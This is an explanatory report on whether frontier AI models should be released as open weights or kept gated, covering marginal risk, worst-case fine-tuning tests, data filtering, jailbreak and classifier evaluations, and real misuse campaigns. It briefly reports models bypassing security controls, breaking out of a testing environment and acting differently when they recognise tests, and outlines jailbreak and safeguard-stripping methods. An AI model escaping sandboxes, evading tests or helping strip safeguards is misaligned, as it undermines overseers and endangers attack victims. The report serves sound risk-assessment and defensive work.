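# Choosing between open weights and gated access for frontier AI models as their hazard rises

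## Forms of access to a model, and what each one lets the developer control

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models let other people use them in two main ways, open-weight release and gated access. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model as files that anyone may download. Under gated access, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The choice between them has become more contentious as frontier models, the most capable of their time, have become skilled at tasks such as finding flaws in software, which helps both those who defend computer systems and those who attack them. Several intermediate forms exist, and a developer may use more than one for the same model.

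### Weights, hosting and APIs

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The weights capture what the model has learned, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost. Malicious fine-tuning uses this technique to remove a model's refusals or increase its harmful abilities.

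An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. "Open source" traditionally means more than this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. That omission matters to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model from scratch, but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model.

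Running a large model still takes expensive equipment. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision. These cost about $200,000, not including servers. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) runs on a personal computer. The paper therefore distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which also depends on money, equipment and skill. Many people who use an open-weight model rent computing power or use a company that hosts the model. Such a host can monitor its customers and cut them off, but the original developer cannot, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another host or to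 private machines.

Most people use a gated model through a website or an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. Either way, the user's text goes to the developer's servers, and only the answer comes back. The developer can require an account, record what users ask, limit how fast they ask it, block individual users and replace the model with a newer one. Solaiman and colleagues count these powers among the benefits of APIs, but they also list drawbacks for users: sensitive data passes to another company, monitoring can become surveillance, and the model can change without notice.

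### The range of forms

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed a middle ground between publishing a system and keeping it private, which he called "structured access". The developer would let outsiders use the system at arm's length, under limits they could not remove by altering it. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described a gradient of release from fully closed systems, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open ones. The six forms below follow the same gradient, with finer divisions where misuse is the concern.

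The most closed form is internal use, in which only the developer's staff can run the model. Outsiders know little about such models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates each advance by its public release and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Internal use does not remove all danger. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their models had bypassed security controls and attacked other organisations' websites (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

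Anthropic offers one underlying model through both general hosted access and vetted access, under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any customer may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations that want Mythos must apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how the safeguards work. Classifiers, which are separate programs that sort incoming requests, stop Fable from answering high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research tasks. An older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers as it learns. In early testing, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and by its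 own assessment the protection is equally robust. Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities, but they don't get unrestricted use of the model.

A developer can also give vetted defenders access to a model before the public gets it. This creates a defender-first window, during which the defenders can repair their systems.

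A developer can also screen applicants and send the weights to those it approves, under a contract. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers this way in February 2023, and within weeks copies were circulating on the open internet. The developer screens each applicant only once, and a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public.

A developer that releases open weights cannot vet users, so it controls only what it builds into the files and writes into the licence. Its default safeguards may include refusal training, training data filtered to remove dangerous material, and licence terms against harmful use. None of these stops a determined user. Özcan and colleagues note that people can fine-tune refusals away cheaply and easily, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it. They are equally doubtful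 about licences, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's terms prohibited.

The most permissive releases drop most licence terms as well. DeepSeek says it publishes all its weights under the MIT License, a short standard licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute or sell them. A model with a permissive licence can still have refusal training, so the last two rows of the table cover parts of a continuum.

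| Form of access | Screening of users | Monitoring | Refusals and filters | Updates | Recall | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, outside the company |
| Vetted access | Identity and purpose | Yes | Yes, looser for approved work | Yes | Yes | Stronger capabilities, but little privacy or independence |
| General hosted access | Account checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use without owning hardware; modification only where the developer offers it |
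| Download for approved users | Once, before download | Only what the contract makes users report | Trained refusals until a user removes them; no server filters | Only if the user installs them | A contractual claim, hard to enforce | Privacy, inspection, modification and independence, within the contract |
| Open weights, default safeguards | None | No | Trained refusals until a user removes them; no server filters | Only if the user installs them | No | Privacy, inspection, modification and independence, within the licence |
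| Open weights, few restrictions | None | No | Few, and removable | Only if the user installs them | No | The same, plus wide freedom to resell and redistribute |

A developer loses almost all control over a model once its files leave the developer's servers. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model because it changes the weights, but filters do not, because they are separate programs on the server. DeepSeek's policy on model risks, published on 3 December 2026, takes account of this difference. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that, under the policy, approval to offer a model on the web or through an API does not by itself permit publication of the weights, and that the company plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched off.

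In the right-hand column, control passes from the developer to the user. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps patient records in the building, and can use one version for years or retrain it as it likes. No supplier can raise the price or close the account. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, a stable version and unrestricted fine-tuning as benefits of local hosting, and observe that a malicious user of a locally hosted model also works unmonitored. A developer cannot give the hospital this independence without also giving it to an attacker who downloads the same files.

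### Opening later, and closing too late

A developer can publish a gated model's weights at any time, but cannot recall them afterwards, because people can keep copying and sharing the files. Open-weight models come "with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. The developer can still take down the official download page or issue a safer version, but these steps only affect cooperative users, and the main worry is users who don't cooperate.

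Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, moved from hosted access to open weights, a direction that remains open to developers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company unveiled its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot also had a commercial reason to release them. It did so, and Raschka includes K3 among the major open-weight releases. During the ten days of hosted-only access, the company could still have decided to withhold the weights.

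A developer that does not yet know whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait before publishing its weights, because it can release them later but cannot recall them. If it gates a model that turns out to be harmless, users lose the benefits of openness only until the developer corrects the mistake. Publishing a dangerous model can do damage for as long as the model remains useful to attackers, even if the two mistakes are equally likely.

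Gating may still be the wrong choice. Delay does harm, some of it permanent, as when a small security team lacks a tool it could have used during an attack. Gated models can also leak, because thieves can steal the weights and competitors can distil a model from its answers. And withholding a model achieves little when the people of concern have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them an adequate version of the withheld capability. A group's acquisition rate is the rate at which it finds a substitute while the model is withheld, and the inverse of that rate is the expected wait. If a group's rate is two a year, withholding the model delays it by about six months on average.

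### Hazard, safeguards and marginal risk

People who argue about a release often use "risk" to mean both hazard and marginal risk. Hazard is the harm that a model's capabilities could enable without any safeguards. A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use harder, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring, identity checks or the removal of dangerous material from training data. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same hazard because they are the same model, but their safeguards differ. Hazard deserves more attention for an open-weight model, because users can remove most of its safeguards.

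Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A model with high hazard can still have low marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. Marginal risk also depends on the adversary. Sophisticated adversaries can seek out substitutes or strip safeguards, so a new release may add little to what they have. Opportunistic adversaries act only when access is cheap and easy, so one convenient download can determine whether they act.

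A known weakness of measuring marginal risk is that if each of ten releases is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total grows large. DeepSeek's policy requires the company to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release, according to 程's 2026 report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Recording the cumulative figure ensures that earlier increases are counted, although it doesn't establish how much total risk is acceptable.

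### One model, or a whole market

Arguments about openness often confuse which form of access a particular model should have with which mixture of forms a market or country should have. A hospital's need for independence from its suppliers is a reason to want some capable open-weight model to exist, but it does not show that any given model should be open, least of all the most dangerous one. Similarly, evidence that one model would help attackers supports gated access for that model but is little reason to gate the others.

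Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI has an interest in the matter because it sells gated models. But Ball's warning is about the mix of access forms and what happens when one crowds out the others, so proving every open model safe would not refute it.

No single developer chooses the mix of open and gated models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, so the cautious company bears the commercial cost while the capability spreads anyway. Governments have more influence over the mix, and they do not always favor fully open or fully gated access. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, which outside observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster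 (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point in the same speech was security and controllability, and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

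### The position in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest American models are gated. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the publicly available models in Raschka's comparison of 3 December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* ranks models from OpenAI, Google and Meta below it and above the best Chinese model.

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had already concluded that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed those from elsewhere. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is now the leading open-weight model. Estimates put it three to nine months behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model is Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December.

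Some Chinese developers have begun to withhold weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen series without them. DeepSeek has made future downloads conditional on a risk assessment, but it says it will continue to publish open weights, and it has not announced plans to close any particular model.

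## Measuring how dangerous a model is in each form of access

A developer that offers gated access to a model needs to know what users can get from the service with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. A developer that plans to publish the weights also needs to know the most harmful version that a capable actor could make from them, because a model that looks safe as a hosted service may be dangerous as a download.

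In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025, written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the model further to bring out its harmful abilities, it scored higher than the experts. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused. Wallace and colleagues consider this measure flawed because a determined attacker will not use the model as released.

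### Four dimensions and four kinds of actor

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) assesses open weights by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm along four dimensions. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese organisation that develops the GLM models and releases weights itself, published the method in November 2026.

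| Dimension | What it covers | Gated model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | The provider sets the rules and can watch use | Anyone can run it in any setting, including one with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause the harm | The provider can limit or remove users | Every kind of actor has the model at once |
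| Enabling capability | What the model can contribute to a particular harm | The abilities of the deployed system | The most that a well-resourced actor can draw out by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders rely on the provider | Defenders can also adapt the model and run it themselves |

A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability together determine the danger, and societal resilience determines how much society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be acceptable in a few years, once companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment rather than a numerical comparison, so two careful assessors could reach different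 answers about the same model.

To judge the threat source, an assessor has to ask which actors could make real use of the model. The framework distinguishes four tiers:

- Ordinary users do not alter the weights. They rely on ready-made software and on published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available tools for fine-tuning.
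- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it, meaning software in which the model carries out a task over many steps.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

Published weights reach all four tiers at once, and people in one tier can help those in another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the altered copy. Ordinary users can then download and run it without knowing anything about fine-tuning. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of such "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, and hundreds made from gpt-oss alone.

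These copies help ordinary users less than you might expect from the numbers. The largest models still need expensive servers, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the danger from frontier models, although renting computing power makes this less of an obstacle. An uncensored copy also has only the abilities of the original. Adding new harmful abilities takes specialist data and much more skill than removing refusals.

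Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a gated model. A gated service's protections reduce some of the danger, so its developer can tolerate a more capable model. Tse and colleagues use this conclusion to place each release in a green, yellow or red zone.

The lower threshold applies to the model's abilities as released, before anyone alters it. A developer that has tested the worst altered version has already accounted for fine-tuning, so it should lower the threshold further only to account for the wider range of users and settings. Otherwise, it will count the danger from fine-tuning twice.

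"Well-resourced actor" is still too vague to test against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the assumed adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would write this description before testing begins, as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Otherwise two developers can both report that a model is safe when one has assumed a lone amateur and the other a state laboratory. Zhang considers this most urgent for open weights, because a developer that has misjudged its adversary can't take the model back.

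### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed the adversary was a group with strong technical skills, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They did not state how long the group could work.

They played this adversary themselves, using OpenAI's training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from hacking competitions.

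The main comparison was with o3, a gated OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below High. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should also fall below High, provided that the tests rank models in order of real danger. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and compared the results with those of human experts where they could.

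The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It could not match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The altered model's average on these was about the same as o3's and roughly three to five points above that of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model. Its lead over the others was small or within the margin of error on three of OpenAI's four tests and clear on the fourth, which covered problems in unpublished protocols.

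The cyber training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below those of o3. On simulated computer networks, where a model must chain many steps together, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

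Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It failed because of more general faults, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Developers work hard to correct these faults in every new model, so a reassuring cyber result from 2025 is weak evidence about later releases. In 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson, although it did not try to attack other organisations.

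Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but that it did not significantly advance the frontier and its marginal risk was small. OpenAI had delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and published the weights in August. The researchers say their results contributed to the decision to publish, in which OpenAI also considered likely threats and available safeguards.

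Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own framework and without external oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. SecureBio, an outside group, helped measure the hazard, which partly answers the objection about oversight, but OpenAI still decided what level was acceptable.

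The experiment also overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with rival open-weight models, but it may understate the absolute hazard. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, and this bias strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk. However, their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. A better-prepared attacker might have drawn more dangerous performance from it.

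Testing cannot remove that second uncertainty, because testers can only report the abilities they managed to draw out. Zhang cites the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic kept the model gated, whereas a developer releasing open weights would have to make an irreversible decision under the same uncertainty.

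### What protects weights after publication

Any protection that lasts after a download has to be in the weights. Refusal training is the most common kind and among the weakest. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid it.

Unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, have done little better. The knowledge usually stays in the weights but is harder to reach. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated a leading method.

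A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They filtered out documents related to biological threats using a list of keywords and, in some versions, a classifier that checked the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

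The researchers then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on biology texts. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data, which quickly disabled the alternative safeguards in the study.

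This resistance is modest in absolute terms. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which a skilled developer could rent. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data would be harder for an attacker to obtain. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Filtering therefore puts the work beyond most skilled developers, but not beyond professional teams and well-resourced actors. However, only the group that makes the first altered copy bears this expense, and if it shares that copy, everyone else can get the restored knowledge for free.

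Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a later training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked these answers, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help. But their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the experiment does not show how much a filtered model could help a novice with a difficult text.

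OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the halving, and found no clear difference in biology. The two studies are compatible because a model can still learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and erred on the side of removing too much.

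O'Brien and colleagues tested small models without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, mostly using multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Larger models may work out more of what the filter removed. The team also suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

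Cyber skills look harder to filter out, since much of what a model needs for hacking it also needs for ordinary programming. Chinese developers are trying to reduce these skills anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They mention no test of whether the reductions survive fine-tuning. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyber offence from training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk.

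Research in 2026 has not produced a dependable alternative. Tse and colleagues find that the available safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a downloader can make. In one newer approach they describe, developers concentrate dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model and withhold that part at release, but researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. A developer should therefore expect to rely less on safeguards in a larger open-weight model than in a smaller one.

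### Biological and cyber hazard

These assessments focus mostly on biological and cyber misuse. Biology has the more severe worst case, because a contagious pathogen could kill people far from where an attacker released it, and nobody could call it back. Most cyberattacks steal data or money or interrupt services, though the worst could disable hospitals or power supplies. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who expects models to become capable of real harm in cyber first and in biology soon afterwards.

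Biology and cybersecurity also differ in how many people can already do serious harm. Few people have the training to make a biological weapon, so the main fear is that a model will help novices make one. Many people can already break into computer systems, and Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to work on a larger scale. Freely shared uncensored copies therefore matter especially in biology, where they could give novices expertise, though novices would still lack materials, equipment and laboratory practice.

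Software companies can sometimes issue a fix within days, whereas a vaccine for a new disease takes months at best to develop and produce. Society can also guard a few steps that a biological attacker must take, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders.

A software fix protects only those who install it, and attackers move quickly. Groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of the first public demonstration of an attack, according to the *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, which sells cyber defences. Many organisations take far longer to act. In October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), attackers used authentication keys from a 2022 file to enter the systems of a Greek government body, which had apparently never replaced the keys.

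A human uplift trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps. Researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and compare their results. Zhang lists such trials among the three main methods of testing for misuse, alongside automated tests and attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour. OpenAI's biology threshold is about how much a model helps novices, but the gpt-oss study used written questions and involved no novices. A model can score well on such questions without enabling a novice to do the laboratory work. A weak score is better evidence, because it suggests that the model lacks something a novice would need.

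In cybersecurity, investigators can observe real attackers at work. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typing commands on a victim's network typically manages up to 40 an hour, while attackers using an AI system called ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This is not a controlled comparison, and many of those commands may have achieved nothing, but it supports OpenAI's expectation that AI would help existing attackers do more.

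The two hazards justify caution for different reasons. The evidence that a model would help a novice make a weapon is weak, but a mistake could be catastrophic and slow to repair. In cybersecurity, the evidence of harm is much stronger, though the typical loss is smaller. Defenders can also use a delay of even a few months to fix known flaws.

### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

The best-documented misuse of an open-weight model is a campaign that CrowdStrike described on 29 October 2026. On 17 October, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda had begun using ARTEX, software that connects a language model to hacking tools, keeps a shared record of what the agents have learned and divides an intrusion into tasks. ARTEX contains no model of its own. Help Net Security reports that the group ran it mostly on DeepSeek and used it against more than 200 organisations in at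 least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

Estimates of the damage vary. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers went on to act inside the systems of nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA, the company later told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

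The agents worked on several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that this probably lets one operator attack more targets than they could manually. The techniques were familiar, and a person gave instructions in Chinese at important points. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group dismissed the attackers as unsophisticated and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human control. If he is right about their skill, the case is more worrying, because AI would also be helping attackers below the top tier.

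The campaign is weaker evidence about open weights than about AI in general. DeepSeek offers its models for download and as a hosted service, and Help Net Security, iTnews and Ding and Anderson do not specify which the attackers used. If they used the hosted service, gated access failed to stop them, even though DeepSeek should have been able to see a single intrusion that used about 1.4 billion input tokens. If they ran downloaded weights on their own machines, DeepSeek had no way to notice or stop them. The attackers also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and the documentation for ARTEX suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group might therefore have carried out much of the same campaign without DeepSeek's weights.

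Kaspersky, another security company, described a smaller campaign in November against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and then installed an AI-directed agent, which helped them take over the networks' main administrator accounts within three to four days. According to Help Net Security, the language model ran on the attackers' own server. If that is literally true, they had the weights, and no provider could have cut off their access to the model.

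## Testing how well gated access holds

A provider can cut off a user only after it notices something wrong. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or Russia and bans criminal use everywhere, yet its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies, extortion gangs and several Chinese competitors that used the model. The value of gated access depends on how many such users it keeps out and how much the rest do before the company catches them.

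Testers can directly attack two of the five parts of a typical gate, refusal training and filters, so independent results exist for both. Evidence on the other three comes mostly from cases that a developer caught, which don't show how many it missed.

| Part of the gate | What it catches | What it misses | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People who won't give a real name; users in barred countries | Stolen accounts and resellers | Share of planted false applicants who get in; price of a working account |
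| Refusal training | Openly harmful requests | Disguised requests, or harmful tasks split into innocent-looking pieces | Share of harmful requests the model answers |
| Input and output filters | Dangerous content in the fields they cover | New disguises and other fields | Expert hours needed to get past; share of honest requests blocked |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across many requests or accounts | Brief misuse, or traffic spread thinly | Share of planted campaigns caught, and how soon |
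| Suspension | Users with one account | Groups with spare accounts | Time until a banned user returns |

### Identity checks

An ordinary account usually requires little more than an email address and a payment card, and criminals can fake or steal both. Proxy services resell access to people the developer would turn away. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic together to make abuse harder to detect. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, another replaces it.

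Stricter checks at sign-up don't help when a criminal takes over an honest customer's account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for it, took API keys (passwords that let software use a model) from companies they had hacked. Anthropic found that they used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic now demands proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. The company has seen no attempt to distil Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. That is some evidence in favour of vetting, although there are also fewer accounts to steal when the group of customers is small.

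### Refusals and filters

Most users of a hosted model cannot retrain it, so those who want a forbidden answer look for wording that gets one. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Developers' choices in training therefore matter a great deal against someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet. The comparison did not measure the other techniques a determined attacker would try next.

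In early 2025 Anthropic introduced a second check called constitutional classifiers, filters that screen both requests and answers against written rules about dangerous content. In automated tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*, they also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version, which human testers had attacked, refused too many requests to be practical. A developer can nearly always stop more attacks by blocking more legitimate requests, so an attack success rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

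The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly any harmful request in a field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

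A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break would deter almost anyone acting on impulse, but a state could easily put in that much work. The safeguard also stops amateurs only while the experts keep their method to themselves. Once a method is public, the developer can at least block it for everyone.

OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 gives an example of the layers working together. AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting answers. One technique got past every layer, and OpenAI began work on a fix. OpenAI said that anyone developing that technique on an ordinary account would have triggered many flags and eventually lost the account. AISI had OpenAI's permission, so its test measured how well the filters worked without the threat of suspension.

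AISI researchers automated this kind of search in February 2026. Their method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, learns only from whether a filter blocks each attempt, and it defeated both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. Judging each request separately is a poor defence, but the method triggers the filter many times, so the researchers recommend that developers look for patterns across requests.

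Safeguard tests may also overstate how often a model refuses, because the model may refuse more often when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

### Monitoring and suspension

Monitoring can build up evidence over time. Suppose a monitor flags each harmful request independently with probability *p*. An attacker who needs *n* requests escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, someone who needs one answer escapes 95% of the time, while someone who needs 100 escapes only about 0.6% of the time. In practice, requests are not independent, because an attacker who finds wording that gets past the monitor will reuse it. Even so, a developer has a much better chance of noticing a long hacking campaign than a few questions about a pathogen.

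Anthropic disclosed such a campaign in November 2025. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and it concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators got past refusal training by telling Claude that it was working for a security company and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected.

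Gated access did not prevent these intrusions, but it let Anthropic interrupt the campaign and warn victims. The method continued to spread after the disclosure, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen it used by every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

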